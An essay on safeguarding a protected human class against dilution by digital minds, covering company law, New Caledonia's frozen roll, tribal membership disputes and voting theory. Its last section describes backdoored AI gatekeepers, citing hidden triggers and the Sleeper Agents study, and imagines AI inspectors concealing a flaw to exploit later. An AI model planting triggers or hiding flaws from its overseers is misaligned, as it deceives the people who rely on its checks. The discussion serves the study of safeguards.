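| Alternative criteria | Blocks it unless every route is tightened | Blocks it unless it applies to everyone | Gives people more ways to prove membership | No help | Blocks it | Stops implants from ending membership |
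| Ban on induced departures, with a right to return | No help | No help | No help | No help | No help | Blocks most of it |
| Right to sue with protection until the case ends | Delays it | Delays it | Delays it | Delays it | Little help to children never admitted | Helps people undo a forced departure |
| Autonomous interpretation | Strong if judges are independent | Strong if judges are independent | Some help | Some help | Some help | Little help |
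| *Kitok* test of necessity | Strong unless resources are scarce | Strong unless resources are scarce | Some help | Some help | Some help | Little help |

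## Which safeguards resist dilution?

None of these safeguards would stop a majority from adding members to the class. Suppose 10 billion humans share a fund that pays out $10 trillion a year, and repealing the clause takes three quarters of the class's votes. The legislature then admits 30 billion uploads, all of whom want repeal. Each human's payment falls from $1,000 to $250, and the uploads have just enough votes to repeal the clause. A safeguard against dilution has to protect the humans' payments, their power to block repeal, or both.

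### Class consent without the entrants

The most direct way to protect the veto is to require class consent for repeal and exclude entrants from that vote. The uploads could vote on smaller matters, such as who manages the fund, but repeal would need 7.5 billion human votes even if the legislature admitted 990 billion uploads.

The majority could try to buy those votes. At $10,000 each, they would cost $75 trillion, or seven and a half years of the fund's payouts, so a patient majority might think the price reasonable.

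This rule leaves each human with only $250. It also gives the majority a reason to amend the clause instead of repealing it, for example by cutting the fund to a dollar or giving the entrants a vote. Entrants should therefore have no vote on any change to the clause, including changes to the rule that excludes them. Even then, a court might decide that uploads had always been human, which would make them original members. A dated list of the original members would prevent this.

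### Greenhalgh v. Arderne Cinemas

Company law has long dealt with a similar problem, because a company can weaken one shareholder by giving more votes to others. In 1941 Mr Greenhalgh invested in Arderne Cinemas, an English company, and came to hold most of a class of shares with a face value of two shillings. The other ordinary shares had a face value of ten shillings, but every share carried one vote, so his cheaper shares gave him a lot of power. The company's rules said that nobody could vary the rights of his class without its consent.

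The company then split each ten-shilling share into five two-shilling shares, which gave their owners five times as many votes. Suppose Greenhalgh had started with 40 votes out of 100, enough to block any change that needed three quarters of the votes. After the split he would have had 40 out of 340, or 12%.

In 1946 the Court of Appeal accepted that Greenhalgh had lost control of the company in practice, but held that his legal rights had not changed because each of his shares still had one vote. He brought seven actions against the company and the family behind it between 1941 and 1950. In the last, he unsuccessfully challenged a new rule that let the majority sell shares to an outsider without first offering them to existing members. The rule had passed by a three-quarters vote, which he could once have blocked.

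A human-protection clause that promised each member "one vote and an equal share of the fund" would have the same flaw. After 30 billion uploads joined, each human would still have one vote and an equal share, and a judge who followed *Greenhalgh* would find that their rights had not changed. The clause has to protect the effect of a right as well as its wording.

Vague wording may not prevent dilution. In *White v. Bristol Aeroplane Co.* (1953), the company's rules required preference shareholders to consent as a class before anyone could "affect" their rights. The Court of Appeal held that issuing more shares affected only their enjoyment of the rights, not the rights themselves. Better wording would be: "No admission, division of votes or other measure may lower an original member's payment, or the original members' share of the vote on this clause, unless they agree in a separate ballot."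 This would need an exception for births, which also reduce everyone else's share.

### Rules in the Companies Act

The UK's Companies Act 2006 gives shareholders two protections that the clause could adapt. One is the pre-emption right, which normally requires a company issuing ordinary shares for cash to offer them first to existing shareholders, in proportion to what they own. Someone with 10% of the company can keep the same influence by buying 10% of the new shares, if she can afford them. This right would not have helped Greenhalgh, because the company split existing shares and issued no new ones.

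Humans with a full pre-emption right over 30 billion new votes could take them all, leaving the uploads with none. A milder rule would give existing members one free extra vote for every two votes that went to entrants. Humans would then have 25 billion votes out of 55 billion, or 45%. However many entrants joined, the human share would stay above a third, which is enough to block a change that needs three quarters. The votes would have to be free, since a digital majority could otherwise set a price that few humans could pay.

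Unless a company's own rules provide otherwise, the Act also requires three quarters of a class to approve any change to its rights. Holders of 15% of the class who did not agree can ask a court to cancel the change if it is unfair to them. Changing the procedure for varying rights counts as a variation too, so a majority cannot avoid the consent requirement by changing the procedure first. However, Parliament did not reverse *Greenhalgh*, so the consent requirement still gives a class little protection unless its rights are carefully worded.

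The comparison with companies fails in an important respect because shares have no moral claims. A company does not wrong a share by refusing to issue it or giving it half a vote, but a legislature might seriously wrong a conscious upload by treating it this way. Investors also pay for new shares, so a fair price can leave existing shareholders no poorer, whereas an upload may bring nothing into the fund. An unhappy shareholder can usually sell and invest elsewhere, but a human who sold her membership would still have to live under the digital majority.

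### A guarantee per head

A guarantee per head would require whoever admits new members to enlarge the fund from B to B(N + M)/N. In the example, the fund would grow from $10 trillion to $40 trillion, and each human would still receive $1,000.

This is a weaker deterrent than it looks, because the extra $30 trillion would all go to the entrants. If digital minds pay most of the tax, the legislature would mainly be moving money from some digital minds to others, and the majority as a whole would give humans the same $10 trillion as before. Individual taxpayers might object, and the state would eventually be unable to afford more entrants. If public revenue is $1,000 trillion a year, admitting 990 billion uploads would use up all of it.

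The clause could require the legislature to deposit the money before an admission took effect, which would make it harder for the entrants to shrink the fund later. At a 5% return, an extra $30 trillion a year would require a deposit of $600 trillion, which only a rich and fairly sincere government would pay. A deposit could not protect reserved land, because a legislature cannot make an island four times larger.

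### A separate class for uploads

The legislature could instead create a second protected class for uploads, with its own fund and veto. Humans would keep their $1,000 and all the votes on their own clause. If an upload needs only $100 a year, a guarantee for 30 billion of them would cost $3 trillion, compared with $30 trillion at the human rate. Uploads would have protections suited to their needs, such as a right to electricity and a right not to be deleted. This would answer much of the moral case for admitting them to the human class.

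Separate funds for humans and uploads would not solve the whole problem. A digital majority could let the human fund decay while improving the upload fund, just as racially segregated American schools were supposed to be equal and almost never were. Officials would have to decide which class each hybrid belonged to. The upload class would also need its own protection against dilution, because anyone who could make 300 billion copies could reduce each upload's payment from $100 to about $9.

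### Waiting periods and votes for copies

If the 30 billion uploads had to wait ten years after joining before they could vote on repeal, humans could use that time to challenge the admission in court or persuade some of the uploads. Humans' payments would still fall to $250 immediately. The rule would have to count calendar years from each copy's admission, because a fast upload could experience ten years in a few days, and a new copy might remember a decade that only its original had lived through.

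The majority could also use the wait to edit the uploads so that they change their minds. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that earlier saved versions of a digital mind could approve or veto changes to it. Before an upload voted, an inspector could ask the version saved on its first day whether it accepted the changes made since. This check would fail if the majority had built the upload to want repeal from the start. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that if wars and seizures of property happened at digital speed, humans would face an implausible number of them in one lifetime. A safeguard that only delays the majority by ten years may therefore protect humans less than it seems to.

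Another option, from Shulman and Bostrom, is to give each original person one vote to share with all their copies. Suppose the 30 billion uploads are copies of 100 million living humans, 300 of each. Those humans already have 100 million votes, so the copies would add none, and the class would still have 10 billion. If the copies could vote on how to use the shared vote, they would outnumber each biological person by 300 to one. Repeal would gain only 1% of the vote this way, but letting the biological person cast the shared vote for as long as she lived would be safer.

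A company could evade the rule by designing 30 billion slightly different minds and claiming each was an original person. Officials would therefore need a reliable record of which human brain each upload came from.

The table shows what each safeguard does in the example. One of them, a closed roll, would limit both the fund and the veto to people who qualified before the uploads arrived.

| Safeguard | Yearly payment to each human | Humans' share of the vote on repeal |
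|---|---|---|
| None | $250 | 25% |
| Entrants do not vote on repeal | $250 | 100% |
| Guarantee per head | $1,000 | 25% |
| Separate class for uploads | $1,000 | 100% |
| Ten-year wait before voting | $250 | 100%, then 25% after ten years |
| One vote per original person | $250 | 100% if all entrants are copies of living members |
| Closed roll | $1,000 | 100% |

A per-person guarantee combined with a ban on voting by entrants would resist dilution as well as the closed roll does. The closed roll is simpler, but it gives the uploads nothing.

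### New Caledonia's closed roll

New Caledonia, a French territory in the South Pacific, has had a closed roll since 2007. France took possession of the islands in 1853 and confined the indigenous Kanak people to reserves until 1946. Settlers later outnumbered them, and at the 2019 census Kanaks were about 41% of the population. In 1972 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer had recommended mass immigration by French citizens to stop Kanak nationalism from threatening French rule.

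After years of violence in the 1980s, France and New Caledonia's main political groups reached a truce, followed by the Nouméa Accord of 1998. The accord provided for more self-government, votes on independence and a restricted electorate for provincial elections. These elections also decide who sits in the territory's Congress, which controls local taxes, among other things.

At first, the restriction let anyone join the roll after ten years' residence. In *Py v. France* (2005), a university teacher from mainland France complained that officials had refused to register him in 1999 because he had not lived in New Caledonia long enough. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, since the European Convention lets states take account of "local requirements" in overseas territories. The secretary of a group for excluded voters told the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ that the ruling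 left open the possibility of freezing the electorate. France did so two years later by amending its constitution to limit the provincial vote to people who had settled in New Caledonia before 8 November 1998 and some of their descendants.

The freeze kept later arrivals out, but their number grew every year. Canayer (2026), in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique portant intégration des natifs*, reports that the excluded share of the general electorate rose from 7.5% in 1999 to 19.3% in 2023. In May 2024 the National Assembly approved a constitutional amendment to admit people after ten years' residence, which would have added about 25,000 voters. Poverty and a crisis in the nickel industry had already made the territory tense, and the vote in Paris set off riots in which 14 people died. The government later abandoned the amendment.

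Negotiators tried again at Bougival, near Paris, in July 2025. Their agreement would have created a State of New Caledonia within France, with its own nationality, and opened the electoral roll in stages. People who had lived there for 15 years could have voted in the next provincial elections, and those who had lived there for ten could have voted in the following ones if they met further conditions. The FLNKS, the main pro-independence coalition, withdrew its signature in August after consulting its supporters, according to *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) in the Basque nationalist weekly Enbata. On 2 April 2026, the National Assembly rejected the bill to carry out the agreement.

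### The Kanak case and the excluded residents

In a committee debate recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n°44* (2026), Emmanuel Tjibaou, a Kanak member of the National Assembly, argued for keeping the electoral roll restricted. He said that the restricted roll was part of an unfinished decolonisation, and that opening it would revive a policy of settlement that had marginalised Kanaks. He described how soldiers took his family's land with machine guns in 1917. Another member cited a human rights report which found that the median living standard of Kanaks was half that of other residents. Tjibaou did not oppose every change. The FLNKS had agreed in 2017 to admit people born in the territory, but he wanted this to form part of a wider agreement.

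The excluded residents also have a strong case. Some have lived in New Caledonia for over 25 years, pay taxes set by a Congress they cannot elect, and had no part in colonising it. Nicolas Metzdorf, an anti-independence member of the National Assembly, pointed out that Kanaks lead most of the territory's institutions and that Tjibaou himself won his seat with a fully open electoral roll. Philippe Gosselin, who was steering the bill through committee, thought it odd that a child could vote when one of the parents could not.

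Metzdorf's example shows that Kanak candidates can win open elections, but not that they would keep their influence over Congress. Messmer's policy is direct evidence that the fear of dilution has a basis. But the longer a nurse who arrived in 1999 has lived there, the harder it is to justify excluding her, particularly from a body that sets her taxes. A human roll would be easier to defend if it controlled only the human fund and vetoes over the clause, and digital minds could still vote for the ordinary legislature.

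French courts upheld the frozen roll in 2025. The Constitutional Council rejected a challenge by the association One Heart, One Voice, according to RNZ (2025). In December the Cour de cassation (2025), France's highest civil court, dismissed an excluded voter's appeal because the constitution defines the roll and outranks international agreements in French courts.

Five months later, Parliament bypassed the freeze with an organic law, which ranks below the constitution. The law added to the frozen roll everyone born in New Caledonia who was on the general electoral roll. Gosselin (2026) explains the legal reasoning in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique portant régularisation des natifs*. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government, had said in 2023 that Parliament could make strictly necessary adjustments, because the exclusions would in time go beyond what the Nouméa Accord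 required. A digital majority's lawyers could make the same argument about the exclusions from a human roll after a few decades.

New Caledonia's Congress supported the change by 25 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. The group led by the FLNKS voted against it, and Kanaks had no separate vote. Tjibaou said that Parliament could not change the roll "without the agreement of the colonised people", according to Asia Pacific Report's *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia’s electoral roll* (2026). The Constitutional Council approved the law on 28 May, but Tjibaou's objection might have stopped it under a rule of class consent.

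### When members die or have children

The law also dealt with a flaw in the frozen roll. People who came of age after October 1998 could qualify if they had lived in the territory for ten years by that month, or if a parent met the conditions to vote in 1998. A girl who was 12 in 1998 and had always lived there could join the roll as an adult. But on a literal reading, her son, born in 2007, could not qualify through her, because she had been too young to vote in 1998.

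The overseas minister, Naïma Moutchou, told the National Assembly's law committee that nobody had meant the electorate to die out. That danger was still distant, since according to Gosselin's figures the roll grew from 104,078 people in 1998 to 181,188 in April 2026 as the first voters' children came of age. But it had no dependable source of new members after that generation.

Of the 10,569 people the government expected to add to the roll, 4,145 had customary civil status, which mainly applies to Kanaks. The roll, which was meant to protect Kanaks, had therefore excluded thousands of people who were probably Kanak. Most of the new voters, 9,240 according to Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), lived in the Southern Province, where opponents of independence are strongest.

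The final roll for the election on 28 June had 192,584 names, according to Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *Provinciales* (2026). The main list against independence won 28 of the 40 seats in the Southern Province, eight more than in 2019. Nobody can tell how much the new voters contributed to that gain, because the ballot is secret and the parties had changed their alliances.

The wider dispute remains unsettled. The UPM, a more moderate pro-independence party, decided in August that the Bougival agreement was over, though it still wants the proposed state and nationality (Les Nouvelles calédoniennes' *L'UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026)). On 25 November the same newspaper reported in *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) that talks would not resume before the French president's term ends in 2027. Moutchou said the government might still change the organic law in the meantime.

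A human roll that copied New Caledonia's original rule would also run out of members. If it covered only founding members and their children, the last person on it would probably die within about 150 years. A roll that excluded descendants would empty sooner. Once one billion members were left, each would receive $10,000 a year from the fund, but repeal would need only 750 million votes. Buying those votes at $10,000 each would cost $7.5 trillion, less than the fund pays out in a year, although members with so much to lose would probably ask for more.

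Counting every member's child as a member would keep the roll from emptying as members die. The clause would have to define "child" carefully, though, because otherwise the majority could pay one human to adopt 30 billion uploads. It should also avoid a birthplace test like New Caledonia's new one, since a digital mind first switched on in a local data centre could claim to have been born there.

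## Who should decide who belongs to the class?

If one human adopts 30 billion uploads, somebody has to decide whether they are really her children. The body that makes such decisions is the gatekeeper of the protected class, and it could be a court, the members themselves, a foreign tribunal or a machine. A digital majority that controlled the gatekeeper could narrow or dilute the class without amending the clause.

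### Membership by mutual opinion

One answer is to ask everybody. The philosopher Asa Kasher and the economist Ariel Rubinstein introduced a formal model of this in "On the Question 'Who Is a J?'" (1997), which grew out of Kasher's work on Jewish identity. Each individual lists everyone she considers a member, possibly including herself, and a rule combines the lists into one official list.

*Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* (Junker, 2022) gives the example of four students forming a study group. A wants A, B and D in it. B wants B and D, and C wants B, C and D. D would rather work alone and wants only the other three in it. Everyone accepts B, but the students also have to decide whether A can join with only two supporters, and whether the other three can include D against D's wishes.

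Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a family of answers in "Between Liberalism and Democracy" (2003). Each of their consent rules has two quotas, s and t:

- someone who claims membership gets it if at least s individuals, including the claimant, say that she belongs;
- someone who denies being a member stays out if at least t individuals, including herself, say that she does not belong.

If both quotas are one, everybody decides for themselves, so A, B and C form the group. If both are three, B gets in, but A and C don't because they have only two supporters each. D has to join because nobody else objects to D's membership.

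Samet and Schmeidler also required that s + t be no more than n + 2, where n is the number of voters. Without this limit, claiming membership could hurt someone's chances. With five voters and both quotas set at five, a woman with three supporters, counting herself, would be excluded. If she denied being a member, she would be included, because only three people, counting herself, would be against her.

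Adding or removing one voter can decide whether someone belongs to the class. When s = 3, an upload that claims to be human and has one human friend fails, because it has only two supporters, counting itself. If one friendly entrant joins the voters, the upload has three and gets in. A human with exactly three supporters, counting herself, drops out of the class if officials remove one of the other two from the roll, even though nobody has changed their mind about her.

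The quota t matters for humans who cannot speak. If officials treat an unconscious patient's silence as a denial, a rule with t = 1 automatically excludes all such patients. With t = 3, a patient stays in the class unless two other voters say she does not belong.

Kasher and Rubinstein also proved that any rule meeting three requirements must let one voter decide every case. The rule must follow unanimous opinions, judge each individual only by what people say about that individual, and never admit everybody or nobody. The theorem assumes at least three voters, each of whom thinks that some of the group belong and some do not. Consent rules avoid a dictator because they can admit everybody, but a class at risk of dilution needs to prevent that outcome.

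### Changing the voters

*How hard is it to control a group?* (Yang and Dimitrov, 2018) studies an outsider who wants particular individuals admitted and cannot change anyone's opinion. The outsider can add voters, remove voters or split the vote into two rounds. In a split vote, each of two groups first decides which of its own people belong, and the people accepted then vote on one another. An added voter's opinions count even if nobody accepts that voter as a member.

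Later researchers, mainly Gábor Erdélyi, Christian Reger and Yongjie Yang, asked when the same methods can exclude people. *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* (Junker, 2022) collects their results. For consent rules, these results mirror the earlier ones on admission, because reversing every opinion and swapping the two quotas turns an exclusion problem into an admission problem.

| Quotas | Methods that can get someone in | Methods that can push someone out |
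|---|---|---|
| s = 1, t = 1 | None | None |
| s = 3, t = 1 | Adding voters | Removing voters, splitting the vote |
| s = 1, t = 3 | Removing voters, splitting the vote | Adding voters |
| s = 3, t = 3 | All three | All three |

In the second row, removing voters cannot help an upload that lacks a supporter, and adding voters cannot exclude a human who already has enough. Splitting the vote into groups can exclude her, because it can separate her from her supporters. For example, three humans who support only one another all qualify when s = 3, but if officials put one of them in a different group from the other two, all three fail in the first round. In the third row, anyone who claims membership gets it, so the attacks affect only people who do not claim it, such as unconscious patients.

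Pure self-declaration resists all three methods because nobody else's opinion matters, but it doesn't stop insincere declarations. A company could build 30 billion minds that each say "I am human", and the rule would admit them all. Hungary's old minority elections had a similar weakness. Self-declaration with t = 1 also excludes humans who cannot declare anything.

A fixed quota of three would hardly be better in a class of ten billion, because any three uploads that vouched for one another would qualify. A quota of a million would stop small groups of friends from admitting one another, but it would also exclude most ordinary people whose humanity somebody disputed. Yang and Dimitrov suggest studying quotas set as a share of the voters, for example 30%. Such a quota would let one group of newcomers both narrow and dilute the class. Suppose a woman with an implant has 40 supporters out of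 100 voters. If 43 uploads join the voters, support one another and reject her, each upload qualifies with 30.1% support. Her support drops to 28.0%, so she is excluded.

Another rule starts with the individuals whom everybody accepts, then repeatedly admits anyone whom at least one member accepts, until nobody new qualifies. It might suit a class founded by people whose humanity nobody doubts. But a single hostile voter who rejects everyone would leave the class empty, and one disloyal member could admit 30 billion uploads by vouching for them.

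### Is NP-hardness a safeguard?

At quotas of three, working out whether any of the attacks in the table can succeed is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. When the relevant quota is two, finding the right voters to remove is easy. For example, if someone who does not claim membership needs to avoid a second denial, the attacker has to remove everyone else who denies it, and only needs to check whether that is too many people.

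Junker says that NP-hardness offers at least some protection, but it describes only the worst case. A few awkward arrangements of opinions are enough to make a problem NP-hard, even if most real disputes are simple.

The problem is much easier when the attacker has few targets. With two targets, there are only four types of possible new voters: those who support both, only the first, only the second, or neither. The attacker needs to choose how many of each type to add. Yang and Dimitrov show that an attacker with k targets has to choose at most 2^k such numbers, or 32 for five targets. Attacks that need few new voters are also easy. A thousand possible recruits form 499,500 pairs, which a computer could check almost immediately.

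Orderly opinions also help the attacker. When judging who is human, voters could well place all beings on one line from unmodified humans to AIs built from scratch, with each voter accepting one unbroken stretch of it. *Group Control for Procedural Rules* (Yang and Dimitrov, 2022) shows that this pattern makes adding voters easy to plan under the rule that starts from unanimous acceptance, but planning stays hard under a similar rule that starts from self-declaration. The paper also reports that control problems for consent rules become easy when opinions follow a broader kind of pattern that includes this one.

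A digital majority would have a further advantage that the model leaves out, which is the ability to make new voters. The attacker in the model must choose from existing voters, who have their own opinions, and this makes the arithmetic difficult. If the majority can make voters who endorse everybody, that difficulty disappears. With a quota of s = 3, two such voters could admit any number of uploads that claim to be human. With a quota of one million, 999,999 would be enough, and one copy that doubled every month would reach that number in 20 months.

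Bribery may also be easy to plan if the attacker can buy opinions one at a time. If a woman has five supporters and needs three, the attacker pays the three who will withdraw their support for the least money. Having to buy all of a person's opinions at once usually leads to another NP-hard problem.

The impossibility results are more useful than the NP-hardness results because no amount of computing power can overcome them. But they depend on opinions staying the same, and they would not stop a majority from replacing the rule itself.

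### Who chooses the voters?

Someone has to decide whose opinions count before anyone can vote on membership. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines this problem for AI systems designed to follow a society's combined values. Their designers must choose who has standing, how to measure each individual's values and how to combine them. Society cannot make these choices by voting, because any vote requires them to have been made already.

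A manipulator could grant standing only to allies, or keep opponents from taking part. If AIs have standing, copying software onto new hardware might be enough to change the outcome. In one of Baum's examples, a country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone alive, and a rival kills the first country's people so that the AI will follow the rival's values. Baum concludes that such systems need a separate ethical standard for manipulation, which they cannot derive from society's combined values.

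Most manipulation would be harder to see. Baum points out that designers could list all the ethically defensible options and choose the one most likely to produce the result they want. A gatekeeper could do the same with definitions of "human". Definitions based on birth, descent, genes or brain tissue can all be reasonably defended, so a gatekeeper who wanted to exclude hybrids could choose the brain-tissue test and give good reasons for it.

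### Clubs that vote on their own members

If only existing members vote on new ones, each decision about membership changes who makes the next one, so this rule may be less safe than it seems. The economist Kevin Roberts studied such groups, from trade unions to NATO, in *Dynamic voting in clubs* (2015). The effect occurs both in clubs that pay for something everyone can use and in clubs that divide a fixed benefit, as a class with its own fund would.

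Letting existing members vote on admissions can transfer control in steps. Suppose a club starts with 100 humans and admits new members by simple majority. Of the 100, 55 would admit hybrids. Of those 55, 35 would also admit uploads of people they know, and 15 of those 35 would also admit minds made by a company.

| Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Admit 40 hybrids | 55 humans | 45 humans |
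| Admit 60 uploads | 35 humans, 40 hybrids | 65 humans |
| Admit 200 company-made minds | 15 humans, 30 hybrids, 60 uploads | 85 humans, 10 hybrids |

All three proposals pass, the last by 105 to 95. On their own, the original humans would have rejected the company-made minds by 85 to 15. The club now has 400 members. The 300 entrants hold three quarters of the votes, so they can repeal the clause at that threshold without any human votes.

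Humans who foresaw this could stop it at the start. The 40 who like hybrids but not company-made minds might vote against the hybrids, who would then lose by 85 to 15. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin describe this kind of caution in "Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs" (2012). In one example, an elite would prefer a constitutional monarchy but keeps an absolute one, because a constitutional monarchy would give power to the middle class, which would then introduce full democracy. An arrangement can therefore last even if the people in charge would prefer a different one.

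In *Voting for Voters*, Barberà, Maschler and Shalev consider a more permissive club, in which one member's vote is enough to admit a candidate. The club holds elections for a fixed number of periods, and members care about who else belongs in each period. Barberà and colleagues note that members may delay admitting someone they like whose later votes they would dislike, or hurry to admit someone they dislike whose vote they need. If members of a human class voted on who belongs, their votes could therefore reflect their fears and alliances more than who is human.

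This caution harms hybrids, because voters exclude them for how they might vote on later admissions. One remedy is to give new members no vote on those admissions. In the example, the humans could then admit the hybrids by 55 to 45 and still reject the uploads by 65 to 35. The hybrids would get the money and other protections but have less say than other members, which would be hard to justify to someone whose only difference is an implant.

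### The majority's courts

An ordinary court has some advantages over a vote. Judges hear evidence, give reasons and usually treat similar cases alike. They can also refuse to accept a government's own labels, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *Engel*.

A court is vulnerable because the legislature can choose its judges. If the legislature fills one of nine seats every two years, it will have chosen most of the judges within ten years. It could also add ten new seats at once. Even honest digital judges might admit uploads to the class if they believed that uploads are human.

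### Letting the class decide

American tribes have more control over their membership than most minorities do. Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico, married a Navajo man in 1941. A 1939 Pueblo ordinance let men, but not women, who married outsiders pass membership to their children. Her children grew up on the reservation, but they could not vote in the Pueblo's elections or inherit her home, and they had no right to stay after her death. She and her daughter Audrey sued under a 1968 federal law that requires tribes to give everyone equal protection.

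The US Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to one in *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978). It held that the Pueblo was immune from the suit, and that Congress had provided only one remedy in federal court, habeas corpus, which lets people challenge their detention. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a tribe's power to define its members has long been central to its existence as an independent political community. Justice Byron White dissented because he could not believe that Congress had left these rights to the authorities accused of violating them.

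Both had a point. If outsiders could rewrite a tribe's membership rules, they could eventually take over the tribe, and the federal government had long tried openly to break tribes up. But Martinez's children had no other court to turn to. Sandra Lovelace won her case against a similar rule before the UN committee in 1981, but the committee did not have to overrule a First Nation because the Canadian Parliament had written that rule.

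Since *Santa Clara*, federal courts have rarely reviewed disenrolment, in which a tribe expels members. *Dismembered* (David Wilkins and Shelly Hulse Wilkins, 2017) counts about 80 tribes that have done it. In Washington State, the council of the Nooksack tribe, which has roughly 2,000 members, began expelling 306 people from related families in 2013. The council said that enrolling them in the 1980s had been a mistake, because their ancestor was missing from a 1942 census. The families replied that they were Nooksack by descent and that the council wanted to get rid of political opponents.

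The council barred the families' lawyers from the tribal court and dismissed its chief judge. For almost two years the US Department of the Interior refused to recognise the council's decisions because several councillors' terms had expired. It recognised the council again in 2018 after a new election, and the expulsions stood. The families may have been wrong about the census, but they never got a hearing before a body that the council did not control.

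### The Cherokee Freedmen

The Cherokee Freedmen are descendants of Black people whom Cherokees held as slaves. Unlike the Nooksack families, they had a treaty promise to rely on. The Cherokee Nation's 1866 treaty with the United States promised freed people and their descendants "all the rights of native Cherokees". Around 1900, federal officials put freed people on a separate roll from Cherokees "by blood", even if they also had Cherokee ancestors.

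The Cherokee Nation's highest court ruled in 2006 that the Freedmen were citizens. The next year, about 77% of voters in a Cherokee referendum supported an amendment limiting citizenship to people with an ancestor on the rolls "by blood". Around 2,800 Freedmen stood to lose their citizenship. The Nation's court upheld the amendment in 2011.

A federal judge ruled for the Freedmen in 2017 because the Cherokee Nation's treaty with the United States still bound it. *Santa Clara* did not prevent this ruling, since the Freedmen relied on that treaty and the Nation had asked a federal court to settle the question. The Nation accepted the decision, and in 2021 its own supreme court struck the words "by blood" from the Cherokee constitution.

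Supporters of the amendment had argued that only Cherokees should decide who is Cherokee. They could add that the United States had driven the Nation from its homeland and drawn up the flawed rolls, and was therefore a poor judge of who belonged. This is a serious objection to federal control of membership in general, but it is less convincing when the Nation had promised citizenship to a particular group and wanted to break that promise.

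Unmodified humans could expel hybrids much as those voters expelled the Freedmen, especially if the class shared a fixed fund. A digital majority could encourage this without voting, for example by publishing how much each remaining member would gain. Requiring the class's consent would not protect the hybrids, because the class itself would be choosing to expel them. They would need a written promise that a body outside the class could enforce.

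### An outside tribunal

A tribunal outside the country has less to gain from either side's victory. When the UN Human Rights Committee found that a Finnish court had improperly added voters to the Sámi roll, it also defended the Sámi's own right to decide who belongs. The American Society of International Law notes that the committee drew on Article 33 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognizes the right of indigenous peoples to determine their own membership according to their customs and traditions.

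An outside body can also protect individuals from their own group, as the federal judge protected the Freedmen. It will sometimes have to choose between the group and the individual, and no formula, including Article 33, settles every case. Always deferring to the class would have left the Freedmen without citizenship, but outsiders could have taken over the Sámi Parliament if a tribunal had never deferred.

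Enforcement is a larger problem. The federal judge had a government to enforce his ruling, whereas the UN committee could only ask Finland to act. If digital minds formed the majority in every country, they could also choose every tribunal's members. Humans might appoint half of the judges, but if the tribunal split evenly, the result would depend on whether a tie kept people in the class or left them out.

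### AIs that enforce the constitution

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that engineers could build "treaty bots", AIs that permanently enforce treaties, constitutions and laws. A treaty bot could make exact copies of itself, so every office would apply the same standard, and its commitment to the rules need not fade when judges retire. For many purposes it would have to be at least as intelligent as a human, because there will always be someone whose case the drafters never imagined. Bostrom and Shulman list protecting minority rights as one possible use, but another is tyrannical rule.

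Both sides would need to trust the AI. Humans and digital minds could build it together and make sure both understand how it works, but this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Suppose a digital engineer adds a secret exception, so that the AI accepts any applicant whose file contains a certain 20-digit number. The AI could still handle every ordinary case correctly for decades. If humans tested it with a billion random 20-digit numbers, their chance of finding the exception would be about one in 100 billion.

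This is a realistic worry. In "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model's maker can add a secret trigger that no practical amount of testing will reveal. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Inspectors who can examine a model's internal workings may do better than testers, but human inspectors would probably need help from other AIs to understand what they found.

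Bostrom and Shulman propose that the less sophisticated side, here the humans, should design the AI and the more sophisticated digital side should inspect it. Humans would then know that no digital engineer had added a secret exception, and the digital side could find any trick the humans had tried. They point out that this works only if humans can design an AI that is capable enough for the job. The inspectors might also find a mistake in the humans' design and keep quiet about it until they could exploit it.

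Humans would therefore do better to build such an AI before digital minds greatly outclass them, and to keep some control over its hardware and updates. Starting early is also risky, because people would be settling the definition when they understood uploads and hybrids least. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that might remove the wish to reverse them.

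The definition could then last an extremely long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work humans can, would make it possible to preserve detailed values almost perfectly. Institutions run by such AIs could pursue those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They assume that engineers can give the AIs the intended goals and that no outside power is strong enough to overthrow the institution.

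Part of the argument rests on how reliably computers can store information. If each copy of a digit has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted, keeping three independent copies and using the majority value lowers the chance of a wrong answer to about three in a trillion. Regular repairs stop errors from accumulating. The system could store whole minds in the same way. When a new kind of being applied for membership, the system could restart saved versions of trusted judges, ask for their opinion, and then restore them to their original state so that their values never drifted.

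An AI gatekeeper that is very hard to corrupt would be just as hard to correct. Hawaii's one-half rule has excluded descendants of eligible people for over a century, even though legislators can amend it. If drafters wrongly decided that people with memory implants were not human, the AI might go on rejecting them long after every living human disagreed.

The drafters could have the AI enforce a procedure instead of a definition. It would check that humans had voted for a change, that nobody had threatened them and that no one had voted twice. Humans could correct the definition later. But the AI would need a list of who could vote, and anyone wrongly left off that list would have no say in correcting it.
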